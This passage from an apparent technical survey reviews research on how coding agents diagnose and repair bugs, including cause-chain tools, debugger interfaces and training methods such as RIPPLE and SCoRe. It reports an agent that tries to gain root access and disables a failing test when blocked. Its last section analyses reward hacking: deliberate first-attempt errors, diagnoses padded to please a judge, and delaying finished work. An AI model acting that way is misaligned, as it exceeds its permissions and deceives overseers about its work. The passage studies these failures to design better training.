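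The diagnosis is wrong, even though the output is real and the entry looks careful. The date check removed the order before it reached the filter, so the order would have been missing from the filter's output whether or not the filter worked correctly. Also printing the filter's input would have shown this. The other listed cause was implausible, since a rounding error wouldn't remove a whole order. When the total stays at 280 with the filter turned off, the agent can still call the filter a contributing cause and leave it off.

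Xu and colleagues score the evidence and the diagnosis separately because an agent can cite real evidence for a wrong diagnosis. They check whether the cited evidence appears in the run and whether the diagnosis is right.

The order of entries in the log is only weak evidence that the agent found the cause before choosing a fix. An edit made before the test clearly wasn't based on its result, but even when the test comes first, the agent may already have settled on the fix in reasoning that the log doesn't show. One remedy is to give a second agent the observations without the proposed fix and ask it for possible causes. The two agents may share a false premise if they use the same model, but the second has no earlier fix to justify.

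Whoever reviews the log can also ask what the test would have shown if the diagnosis were wrong. The filter's output would have been the same, so the agent still has to find a test whose result would be different.

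## What happens when the agent is given evidence about the cause

An agent that has already settled on a fix may collect only evidence that supports that fix. To avoid this, ordinary software can collect the evidence and give it to the agent before the first edit. Smytzek and colleagues did this with FORECAST, a program that compares passing and failing tests and lists where they differ. Agents that received the list solved far more issues. But a wrong explanation can be worse for an agent than no explanation.

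### How FORECAST builds a cause chain

FORECAST needs at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some that pass.

1. It runs the failing tests, along with passing tests that use some of the same code. During each run it records details such as which conditions hold, how values compare and which functions call which others.
2. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls. At each function, it looks for the observation that best separates the failing runs from the passing ones.
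3. It drops observations that separate them weakly, keeps at most ten, and puts those in the order in which they occur. The result is a "cause chain".
4. It adds the chain to the end of the issue that the agent receives. Nothing else about the agent changes.

No language model takes part in this, so every entry describes something the program actually did.

The paper's example is a small program that works out arithmetic expressions. Its code for subtraction adds by mistake, so 2 − 3 gives 5. Seven of its nine tests pass, including one for 1 − 0, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same answer. A tool that looks for lines used only by failing tests would therefore miss the faulty line. FORECAST finds 19 differences and keeps four:

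| What happens in a failing run | Score |
|---|---|
| A check for a plus sign comes out false | 0.61 |
| The function that parses additions and subtractions returns a result | 0.61 |
| A multiplication evaluates a subtraction, which happens in no passing run | 0.66 |
| The multiplication reads its left operand, a plain number | 1.00 |

The score is a standard measure of correlation, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

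score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the failing observations with and without the feature, and FP and TN count the passing observations with and without it. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none. For the third entry, one of the two failing tests makes the call and none of the seven passing tests does, so the score is (1 × 7 − 0 × 1)/√(1 × 2 × 7 × 8), or 0.66.

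The third entry is the useful one because it leads the agent to the subtraction code, where it can see the plus sign. The fourth entry's perfect score is an accident of the tests. The failing test, 2 × (1 − 1), has a plain number on the left, while the passing test it is compared with, (1 + 2) × 3, has a sum there. Adding a test such as 2 × (1 + 1), which would pass with a plain number on the left, would lower the score.

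So the agent still has to decide which entries matter. FORECAST joins them with the words "LEADS TO", but unlike Zeller with the sorting program, it never changes a value to see whether the failure goes away. Zeller co-wrote the paper, but by his definition the chain isn't yet a diagnosis. An agent could use it as evidence to make one.

### What the chain did for five agents

Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. They ran five agents with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B, with and without the chain, for 6,000 attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

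| Agent | Haiku alone | Haiku with chain | Qwen alone | Qwen with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0 | 67.0 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| SWE-agent | 53.3 | 71.3 | 23.0 | 54.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7 | 70.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| RepairAgent | 44.3 | 89.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Agentless | 29.0 | 56.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| All five | 48.5 | 70.9 | 31.2 | 56.1 |

Every agent improved with both models, and Qwen with the chain did better overall than Haiku without it. The improvement persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. With the chain, the agents failed to solve some issues that they had solved without it, but for each of these they newly solved about 11 others with Haiku and 30 with Qwen.

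The extra patches mostly seem to be real fixes. One of the researchers compared 50 successful patches from each of two set-ups with the developers' own, and judged that 43 and 45 of them behaved the same way. (This person knew which patches came from runs with the chain.)

Both models ran without thinking, and neither was among the strongest available. A stronger model that thinks before it edits might work out some of this evidence for itself, so it could gain less from being given it.

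#### Which part of the chain helped

To test whether a longer prompt or a few useful file names could have produced the same gains, the researchers ran two of the agents with Qwen and gave them altered versions of the chain. The table shows how many of the 300 issues the agents resolved.

| What the agent received | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (average of three runs) | 118 | 52 |
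| The cause chain (average of three runs) | 198 | 173 |
| The chain from another issue in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| The right entries in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations named in the chain | 125 | 66 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | Not tested |
| The chain and the test output | 234 | Not tested |

Giving the agent a chain from a different issue made almost no difference, even though that chain was about as long and looked just as plausible. Giving it the locations alone kept only about a tenth of the gain. This agrees with the SWE-bench studies in which strong models usually reached the right code and then wrote the wrong fix.

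Only 55% of the chains named a file that the developers had changed. Those chains raised the resolve rate by 24 to 27 percentage points, and the others still raised it by 21 to 23. The agents evidently gained more from the conditions and values in the chains than from being told where to look.

Shuffling the entries removed about 60% of the gain, a surprisingly large effect for a list of at most ten items. The shuffled list was also unnumbered, so the experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of order. Replacing "LEADS TO" with "THEN" made no significant difference, so the gain didn't depend on wording that suggested cause and effect.

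Combining the chain with the test output gave the best result, so it is probably worth including both when giving an agent this kind of evidence.

#### Whose tests were they?

The biggest limit on these results is that FORECAST built its chains from tests that the projects' developers had written for their fixes, and the benchmark used the same tests to score the patches. An agent that starts from an ordinary bug report has no such test. Mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and Agentless never saw these tests, so the chains also gave them test information they otherwise lacked.

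RepairAgent is the best answer to this objection. It could run the developers' tests as often as its budget allowed, with or without the chain, and it still gained more than any other agent, 45 points with Haiku and 40 with Qwen. It didn't just need more time, either. Without the chain, it usually found its successful fixes within the first dozen of its 40 commands, and few came after the thirtieth. So an agent can have the right tests, run them freely and still not extract from them what it needs. (RepairAgent's 89.3% isn't comparable with the other agents' scores, because it could check each patch against the tests that would later score it.)

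RepairAgent's result shows only that the chain adds something to a good test. If an agent writes its own test and misunderstands the bug, FORECAST will trace the wrong failure. Smytzek and colleagues leave that case to future work, and cite earlier research in which tests supplied by users were less helpful for locating and repairing faults than the developers' own.

The results apply fairly directly to a bug that already has a reliable failing test, such as one caught by a project's automatic checks. They apply less directly to an agent whose fix has just failed, because every agent received its chain before the first attempt. FORECAST could in principle trace the edited program and show which differences the failed fix had removed. The researchers suggest a similar check for judging patches, but haven't tried it.

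#### The cost

A chain took a median of 40 minutes of computer time to produce, and the slowest took almost 11 hours. That is longer than a single repair attempt took with every agent except Agentless. About three quarters of the time went into building the tree of function calls, which the researchers think they could speed up.

Making the chain uses no tokens, and it reduced tokens per resolved issue by 60% with Haiku and 50% with Qwen. Haiku's charges fell from $0.85 to $0.49 per resolved issue, not counting the computer time. At its current speed, FORECAST makes most sense when one or two quick attempts have already failed to fix a bug, or when several attempts can share one chain.

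### Why a wrong diagnosis can be worse than an irrelevant one

Giving the agent a chain from another issue did no detectable harm, but that chain had little to do with the failure at hand. Smytzek and colleagues didn't test a chain that was related to the failure but misleading. Xu and colleagues came closer to that case in their critique-swapping experiment, where a misleading critique was worse than no critique.

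The researchers also tried other kinds of critique at the same saved points, and counted a recovery only if it came within eight turns.

| Critique | Recovered | Broke working tests |
|---|---|---|
| From the model used as its teacher in training | 66.5% | 2.1% |
| The agent's own, in full | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| Only the suggested correction | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Only the evidence | 44.7% | 5.7% |
| Generic, with no specific cause or correction | 42.0% | 6.1% |
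| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrong | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The generic critique matched the agent's own in length and style but barely helped, so the benefit didn't come from a pause or from extra text. The wrong critique was consistent with the record of the run but recommended a correction that conflicted with the real cause.

A wrong diagnosis is probably dangerous when it fits the error. If the agent can't reach its database because the network is down, and someone tells it about a fault in the program's date formatting, it will see no connection to the error and carry on as before. But if someone tells it that the password has expired, the explanation fits, so the agent changes a working password. The error remains, and correctly diagnosing the network fault would no longer be enough, because the changed password will stop the program from logging in when the network comes back.

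The rise in broken tests is consistent with agents acting on wrong explanations in this way. But the agent in this experiment may have been unusually vulnerable to them, because its training had rewarded it for following its critiques.

#### How often does a diagnosis need to be right?

These figures allow a rough estimate. Compared with no critique, the agent's own critique raised recovery by 23.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.2. If *p* is the chance that a critique is right, offering it improves recovery on average when

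p × 23.1 > (1 − p) × 14.2

which holds when *p* is above 38%. Broken tests set a stricter limit. The agent's own critique reduced them by 4.4 points and a wrong one increased them by 12.1, so *p* has to be above 73% before critiques break fewer tests on balance.

During periodic reflection, the untrained model's diagnoses matched the evaluator's 55.8% of the time, which is between the two limits. Diagnoses of that quality might rescue more runs but also break more working code. This is only an approximation, because some of the agent's own critiques were presumably mistaken, and ordinary mistakes may do less damage than critiques that were wrong by design.

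#### Evidence the agent already had

The table appears to conflict with FORECAST. Evidence alone raised recovery by only 4.9 points, while the suggested correction alone raised it by 15.6. Yet FORECAST supplies evidence without suggesting a correction, and its effect was large.

The likely explanation is that a critique could cite only what was already in the record of the run. Repeating an error message adds little when the agent has already seen it and doesn't know what to do about it. FORECAST's agents, by contrast, received observations they hadn't made themselves. If this explanation is right, someone who is unsure why an agent's fix failed will help more by adding a new observation, such as the value of a variable just before the failure, than by offering a theory or pasting the error again.

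### Giving the agent a debugger

An agent with a debugger can make such observations itself, but an ordinary debugger is a poor tool for a language model.

*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A function that reports which inputs of a model affect which outputs gave a wrong answer for models nested inside other models. Nothing crashed, so there was no error message to follow. An agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 reproduced the wrong answer, edited the code without investigating, and got the same answer again. It then wrote "Let's modify our approach" without diagnosing why the edit had failed.

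The agent stepped through the program with pdb, Python's standard debugger, for 29 commands without clear progress, then stopped using it. A person can move forward one line by pressing a key, but each step an agent takes requires another call to the model and returns only a small piece of information.

The researchers therefore built an interface that works on whole functions. A single command returns the values a function received, each line it executed, every variable that changed and what the function returned. On the Astropy bug, the output shows that the function `_cstack` receives correct data but returns a wrong matrix. One of its lines fills an array with ones when it should copy the existing values.

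They compared three versions of a simple agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Tools | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 | Cost per task with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 55.0% | 32.6% | 29.2% | $1.02 |
| pdb | 55.8% | 31.2% | 28.4% | $1.62 |
| Function-level interface | 63.8% | 36.2% | 31.4% | $1.28 |

Pdb raised Sonnet's costs by more than half for almost no benefit, and the two weaker models did slightly worse with it. The function-level interface helped all three models. With it, the Sonnet agent solved 62 tasks that it had failed without a debugger. But its total rose by only 44, so it must also have failed 18 tasks that it had solved before. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance.

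#### Do agents use it?

Agents that have a debugger don't always use it or persist with it. Sonnet tried pdb on 191 tasks and abandoned the attempt in 53% of them. Sonnet used the function-level interface on 71% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3 used it on only 28%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that stronger models use the tool more, which would also explain why Qwen3 gained so little from it.

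The agent's instructions explained the interface and included a stage for analysing the root cause. These figures therefore don't measure how often an agent would open a debugger that nobody had mentioned.

#### DebugHarness

*Debugharness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent much more direction. Its system repairs memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as using memory after the program has released it. The system reads the crash report, identifies the type of error and gives the agent advice for investigating that type. The agent must state a hypothesis about the cause, and its instructions penalise it for proposing an edit before checking the hypothesis in the running program.

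For these checks, the agent has GDB, a standard debugger, and a tool that displays memory in more detail. It can also record a run and play it backwards, which helps with memory errors because the crash often comes long after the mistake. In one bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, the program crashed when it called a method that it had already removed. The cause was a missing instruction to clear a cache, in a different file and a function that didn't appear in the crash report. An agent can find it by starting at the crash and tracing the outdated cache entry backwards.

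DebugHarness with DeepSeek-V3.2 produced patches that passed the benchmark's checks for 89.5% of 200 real security bugs. The pass rate was 82.0% with only GDB and 77.0% with no debugger. The version without a debugger kept the advice about error types, so the 12.5-point difference is reasonable evidence that the debugging tools themselves helped. Better diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, though, because a patch that only suppresses a crash can pass this kind of check.

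The requirement to verify a hypothesis is also looser than it sounds. The model decides when it has found the cause, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may start writing a patch before fully verifying its explanation.

Five bugs were solved only by the version without a debugger. In most of them, the compiler had rearranged the program to make it faster, so the debugger showed inaccurate information or none at all. The agent may then have based its patch on a false observation. A wrong critique poses the same danger, but a debugger's errors may be harder to notice because people and agents have good reason to trust it. Sun and colleagues suggest turning off the optimisations that interfere, which works only if the bug still appears without them.

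### Seeing the right line and leaving it

An agent can also find the right line without help and then edit something else. Wang and colleagues, who compared their security-repair agent Kumushi with Codex, looked for this in an older system called PatchAgent. They ran PatchAgent ten times on each bug and examined the 24 bugs it never fixed, treating the location of the developers' patch as the correct one.

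In nine of the 24, PatchAgent never found or examined that location. In another nine, it looked at the correct line but then edited something else. For example, when fixing a memory error in the spelling checker Hunspell, it identified where the fix should go, then patched an incorrect location nearby. In the remaining six, it stayed on the correct line, but its patches either didn't compile or didn't stop the crash.

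Wang and colleagues blame the material that accumulates in the prompt, such as long chains of function calls and code from unrelated files. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun these cases without the extra material. Alternatively, PatchAgent may never have identified why the line mattered. It read the source code and the crash report but couldn't inspect the running program, so it may have had no reason to favour that line over its neighbours. The drift resembles what Kim and colleagues called coherence collapse.

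Kumushi is meant to prevent drift by pointing the agent to a small part of the code. For up to 12 hours per bug, it generates variations of the input that caused the crash and records which functions run each time. It combines these records with the crash report and an analysis of the code, then gives the agent the 20 most suspicious functions.

With the same model, GPT-5.2, Kumushi failed to produce a working patch for 3 of 178 bugs, compared with 24 for PatchAgent. But Codex failed on only 4 without receiving a list, so a capable agent didn't need the list to stop a crash. The list may still help an agent repair the root cause. Reviewers judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's patches that passed every automatic check did so, compared with 77.8% of Codex's. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patches in direct comparisons. Codex also added nearly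 twice as many guards at the point of the crash (13 against 7), where an agent would be expected to make its edit if it hadn't traced the failure further back.

The list may not fully explain Kumushi's better results, because Kumushi's instructions also included advice on writing good fixes, which Codex didn't get. Kumushi also cost more, averaging $4.02 per bug in model charges against $0.86 for Codex.

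## How to train an agent to diagnose and then act on the diagnosis

A correct diagnosis helps only if the agent's next edits follow from it. Suppose an agent can't reach its database, runs a check, and writes that the configuration file points to a server that doesn't exist, but then raises the timeout instead of correcting the server name. Xu and colleagues call this the critique-to-action handoff gap, and they designed their training method, RIPPLE, to close it.

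### Knowing the cause and acting on it

The clearest measurement comes from a version of their model that received separate credit for good diagnoses but none for acting on them. On saved runs that had gone wrong, it found the right cause 80.9% of the time, but its next actions followed its diagnosis only 56.8% of the time. If both figures cover the same runs, the model diagnosed the problem correctly but didn't act on the diagnosis in at least 24% of them.

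Bouzenia and Pradel found much less disagreement between words and actions, with a mismatch in at most 4.8% of the pairs they labelled. But they compared each action only with the thought just before it, so they could have missed agents that began the right repair and later moved away from it. Xu and colleagues looked at the next eight turns.

Chen and colleagues found a related gap when they deliberately broke the environments of otherwise solvable repair tasks. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library, but had no permission to change the source folder. By step 5, the agent had failed to make its edit, seen that root owned the folder, and tried and failed to change the permissions. Only a person could restore access. The agent still kept trying to write to the folder, tried to become root, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

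Across eight models, agents collected enough evidence to show that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, but in 33.5% they still used up their limit of 80 steps. Most of these agents therefore weren't short of information. This doesn't prove that they understood their situation, because a program decided when the evidence was sufficient by matching commands and outputs against a list.

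Part of the remedy needed no training. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents could already stop by submitting unverified work, so the tool probably helped by making clear that stopping was acceptable. The tool made little difference for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

The gap also appears in much simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, using a formula for deciding which to try next. The model identified the right option in its written reasoning 89% of the time but didn't reliably choose it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around small text-based grids and likewise concluded that some failures come from how a model turns information into action.

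### How RIPPLE works

RIPPLE begins with a small teacher model that reads a run up to a certain step and judges whether the agent has made a mistake it could still correct. If so, the teacher writes a reference critique that gives the type of error, the evidence for it, the assumption the evidence refutes, and the direction a repair should take.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a test expected a timeout of 5 and got 30. The teacher cites this result, rejects the assumption that the user's timeout reaches the program's configuration, and recommends making the user's value override the default. In another, a request to a package index times out once. The teacher offers no diagnosis, because one timeout doesn't refute any of the agent's assumptions about the code.

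The teacher is not shown anything that happened after the step it is judging. If it were shown how the run ended, it could name a cause before the agent had any evidence for it, and the agent would learn to guess. This restriction lowers accuracy somewhat, with the teacher's F1 score for finding where a run went wrong at 0.84 when it reads forward through the run, compared with 0.90 for a version that reads the whole run.

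The agent's model, Qwen3.5-27B, then learns by imitating example runs. Some are ordinary runs. In others, Xu and colleagues inserted the teacher's critique where the run had gone wrong and kept the steps that corrected the mistake. This teaches the model to interrupt its work, write a critique and continue, but not to tell a good critique from a bad one.

Reinforcement learning is meant to teach that difference. For each attempted recovery, the training program asks three questions:

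1. Did the model start reflecting within four turns of the point where the teacher first saw the problem?
2. Does its diagnosis agree closely enough with the teacher's, and does all the evidence it cites appear in the run so far?
3. Did the next edits help? The program runs tests after every edit without showing the model the results. A second model answers yes only if the edits followed the diagnosis and made failing tests pass, without breaking others.

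Each answer affects only the part of the run it concerns: the decision to reflect, the diagnosis, or the actions after it. The rule is

credit = h × max(A, 0) + (1 − h) × min(A, 0)

A is the run's advantage, which depends on whether the finished work passed. h is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In the earlier example of four attempts to repair a database connection, the successful run had an advantage of +1.73 and each failed run had −0.58. The rule turns these advantages into the following credits.

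| Diagnosis | In the successful run | In a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1.73 | 0 |
| Unsound | 0 | −0.58 |

In the failed run where the agent found the wrong server name and then broke another test, RIPPLE therefore penalises the careless edit but not the diagnosis.

Suppose that 40% of runs with a sound diagnosis succeed, compared with 20% of runs with an unsound one, and that the advantages stay the same. Under outcome-only training, a sound diagnosis receives an average of +0.35 and an unsound one −0.12. Under RIPPLE's rule, they receive +0.69 and −0.46, so the difference is about two and a half times as large.

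But RIPPLE doesn't remove the reward for a lucky guess like the one in the successful run. If the agent wrote a wrong diagnosis first, that diagnosis gets no reward. If it wrote no diagnosis, its edits aren't part of a recovery and keep the full +1.73. The training program also adds no extra penalty when the teacher detects a problem and the agent doesn't reflect.

The third question may also discourage careful investigation. If the agent spends the eight turns after its critique running experiments and makes no edit, the answer is no. Those experiments then earn nothing in a successful run and lose credit in a failed one, even if the agent found the cause. A quick check followed by an edit avoids this problem, but Zeller's longer chain of experiments might not.

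### What RIPPLE achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on four benchmarks. The SWE-Compass score is an average over several types of coding work, and the other three scores are the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Benchmark | Before training | After RIPPLE | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.6 | 75.9 | 1.3 | −0.2 to 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.8 | 57.3 | 6.5 | 3.9 to 9.1 |
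| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.8 | 73.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 to 7.5 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.3 | 30.7 | 6.4 | 3.2 to 9.6 |

The average gain was 4.8 points. On Verified, which had the fewest runs with recoverable mistakes, the interval includes zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. On Pro, the gain was 1.8 points for the easiest quarter of tasks and 11.9 for the hardest.

Only part of this gain comes from the new way of assigning credit. On Pro, imitation alone raised the score to 53.8%, and outcome-only reinforcement learning brought it to 54.5%. RIPPLE's three questions added the last 2.8 points. The trained model used 17% more tokens than the original, but giving the original model about that many extra tokens raised its score to only 53.2% at best.

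The trained model also kept most of the benefit of having the teacher present. The original model resolved 57.9% of Pro when it could consult the teacher during its work, with nearly five extra model calls per task. Training also made the model much more selective about when to make corrections. In saved situations where nothing had gone wrong, it began a correction 8.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the original model when told to reflect periodically.

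#### Which signal mattered most

The researchers repeated the training, removing the credit for a different stage each time. In the table, a complete recovery means the model reflected at the right time, found the cause, acted on it, and repaired more tests than it broke.

| Training | Right diagnosis | Actions follow the diagnosis | Complete recovery | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 81.5% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
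| Without timing | 80.8% | 73.7% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| Without diagnosis | 69.8% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 54.8% |
| Without action | 80.9% | 56.8% | 43.5% | 54.0% |

Removing the credit for action hurt performance the most. The model still diagnosed about as well as before, but it resolved 54.0% of Pro tasks, compared with 54.5% for the model trained on outcomes alone. That difference is too small to show harm, but the model's much better diagnoses evidently didn't improve its results when training didn't also reward acting on them.

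*Critique-Coder* (2025) reports a similar result. It trained models to judge whether a program was correct. Training only on these judgements worked less well than ordinary reinforcement learning on writing programs, but combining the two beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Judging and repairing programs seem to be partly separate skills, so developers who want a model to do both should probably train it on each.

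Training also has to assign the credit to the right part of the run. Pro fell to 55.2% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the three answers between stages, and was 56.1% when they applied every answer to the whole recovery.

#### When the training helps

An evaluator model sorted 800 saved situations by whether the run already contained enough evidence to find the cause and whether the agent could repair the files with its remaining budget.

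| Enough evidence | Files still repairable | Resolved before training | Resolved after RIPPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 42.7% | 63.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 37.4% |
| No | Yes | 27.2% | 31.9% |
| No | No | 12.8% | 14.5% |

RIPPLE raised the success rate by 20.4 points when both conditions held and by less than 6 otherwise. It mainly taught the model to use evidence it already had. An agent that lacks the evidence needs a way to get it, such as the debugging tools described earlier, and one that has damaged its files may need a saved copy to restore.

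#### How far the results carry

Xu and colleagues trained only one model in one scaffold, so RIPPLE might do less for a stronger model that already recovers well. They also don't fully report the compute used in training, which includes running tests after every edit. Like outcome-only training, RIPPLE can't teach the model anything from tasks the model always fails.

Models made most of the judgements about timing and diagnosis in both training and evaluation. The evaluator came from a different model family than the teacher, and people checked a subset of its labels. Agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.81 for where the problem began, 0.76 for the diagnosis and 0.73 for whether the actions helped. The benchmark scores don't depend on these labels, so they are safer evidence that the method works.

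### Other ways to reward recovery

#### SCoRe

Researchers were rewarding corrections before coding agents became common. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced a well-known early method, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave a model a second attempt at each problem without telling it whether its first answer was right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

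Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't fix this. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which earns as much on the training problems as correcting a mistake. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. It first improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. Then it trains both attempts together and adds a bonus to the second:

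bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

Here α is a positive constant, and each reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus rewards turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalises the reverse. After training, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a different Gemini model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. Without the bonus, the improvement on MATH was 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

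SCoRe shows that a model may need a specific reward for correcting itself, because it can otherwise be easier to learn to get the answer right the first time. However, SCoRe doesn't reward diagnosis, and its model has no test output to diagnose.

#### MURPHY

In *MURPHY* (2025), the model writes several programs for a problem. It then gets each failed program back with the error messages from the tests and makes several new attempts. If one of these succeeds, the failed program that led to it also gets credit.

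Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests and its two revisions pass 30% and 100%. The method's preferred rule raises the first program's reward from 0.2 to 1.0, the reward of its best revision. An alternative rule averages the program's own reward with the mean reward of its revisions, giving (0.2 + 0.65)/2, or about 0.43. The model OLMo-2-7B solved 52.2% of HumanEval within three attempts with the preferred rule and 41.9% with the averaging rule.

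MURPHY beat the strongest competing method by up to 6.2 percentage points with three attempts per problem. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, it led by 4.2 points with five attempts. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so these results are weak evidence of how MURPHY would perform on large projects.

The rule also rewards failures that taught the model nothing. In training, each failed program can have eight revisions. If each revision has a 20% chance of success whatever the first program looked like, at least one succeeds 83% of the time, and the first program gets full credit. Comparing it with other first attempts removes some of this undeserved credit, since they benefit from the same luck.

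#### ICRL

Training can also reward a critique based on what the agent does with it. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both solver and critic. When the solver fails, the critic writes a critique and the solver tries again. The critic earns a full reward if the new attempt succeeds.

The aim is for the solver eventually to manage without the critic. Lin and colleagues therefore take the critique out of the prompt before training the solver on its revised attempt. They also give each token a weight:

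weight = probability without the critique ÷ probability with it

If the solver would choose a token 60% of the time with the critique and 30% without it, the weight is 0.5. If it would almost never choose the token without the critique, the weight is close to zero. This keeps the solver from learning to act on advice it won't have. The solver therefore learns least from the parts of a critique that were newest to it, so the method probably works best on mistakes the solver was already close to avoiding.

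Qwen3-8B averaged 57.8% on household, shopping and search tasks when trained with ICRL, compared with 52.8% when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On mathematics, its average rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. On the household tasks, the trained critic raised the solver's success rate from 90.5% to 95.0% with critiques averaging 57 tokens, while a model four times its size averaged 527 tokens for about the same result. None of these tasks involved repairing software.

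Xu and colleagues adapted MURPHY and ICRL to software repair, using the same starting model as RIPPLE. On SWE-bench Pro, the MURPHY version resolved 55.7% of tasks and the ICRL version 56.0%, compared with 57.3% for RIPPLE. These results are for adaptations, not the original methods, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in RIPPLE's own gain. The more dependable finding is that all three did better than outcome-only training.

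#### ExecCritic

All these methods need good tests to exist already. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained one agent to write a test for a reported bug and another to repair the code. The first agent sees the bug report and the original code, but no repair. If its test fails on the original code, the scaffold locks the test, and the repair agent gets up to five revisions to make it pass.

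The separation matters because an agent that misunderstands a bug can write a wrong patch and then a test based on the same misunderstanding. In one Django bug, the first patch didn't handle an empty list. The separate agent wrote a test that covered that case, the patch failed it, and the repair agent corrected the patch.

Both agents used Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified that the repair agent resolved with tests from different sources.

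| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| The project's developers | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Training both agents raised the result by 11.4 points, but 7.1 of those came from better first patches. Revising with the generated tests added the other 4.3 and required extra computation. Tests from the untrained agent made the result worse, as a misleading critique can. Only 22.2% of that agent's tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 62.2% after training.

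A test like this specifies what the program should do but not why it does something else, so the repair agent can pass it without diagnosing the failure. ExecCritic is therefore better evidence for training agents to check their work than for training them to find causes.

### How a model could game these rewards

A model rewarded for diagnosis or recovery may find a way to earn the reward without getting better at either. Even SCoRe's simple bonus has this problem. Two correct answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, so a model that could reliably correct itself might earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. However, SCoRe also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and there is no sign of deliberate mistakes on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was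 60.0% with and without the bonus.

ExecCritic's reward avoids this incentive. A patch that passes every test earns 1.5 if it is the first attempt and 1.0 if it needed revision. When Tao and colleagues removed the extra reward for early success, the success rate fell from 68.3% to 66.4% for first attempts and from 72.6% to 71.4% for final results. They attribute the drop to the agent learning to put off finishing its solution until it received feedback.

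#### Diagnoses written for the judge

The model could game RIPPLE's second question in a different way, by learning to write diagnoses that resemble the teacher's or by listing so many possible causes that one is bound to match. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports nearly the same behavior in a model rewarded for writing critiques that matched human ones. When the reward counted how many of the human's points the model had covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. After a change to the scoring, longer training led it to repeat the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell. The fix was to have the model that compared the critiques check for repetition first.

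*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might favour length, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. Gaming occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the quality. For a coding agent, the result could be a long, confident explanation of the bug that quotes many log lines but identifies the wrong cause.

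RIPPLE limits the damage. The judge can't create a reward by itself, so a pleasing diagnosis in a failed run earns at most zero. The cited evidence must appear in the run, and the judgement of the edits depends on tests whose results the model can't see.

But an agent still benefits from fooling the judge. In the example where 20% of runs with an unsound diagnosis succeed, an unsound diagnosis receives an average reward of −0.46 if the judge always catches it and +0.35 if the judge never does. Xu and colleagues found that randomly reversing 20% of the training labels lowered the Pro score by only 1.2 points. This suggests that random errors by the judge do little harm, but consistent errors may do more, because a model can learn to exploit a judge that always makes the same mistake.

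#### Critics that get credit for luck

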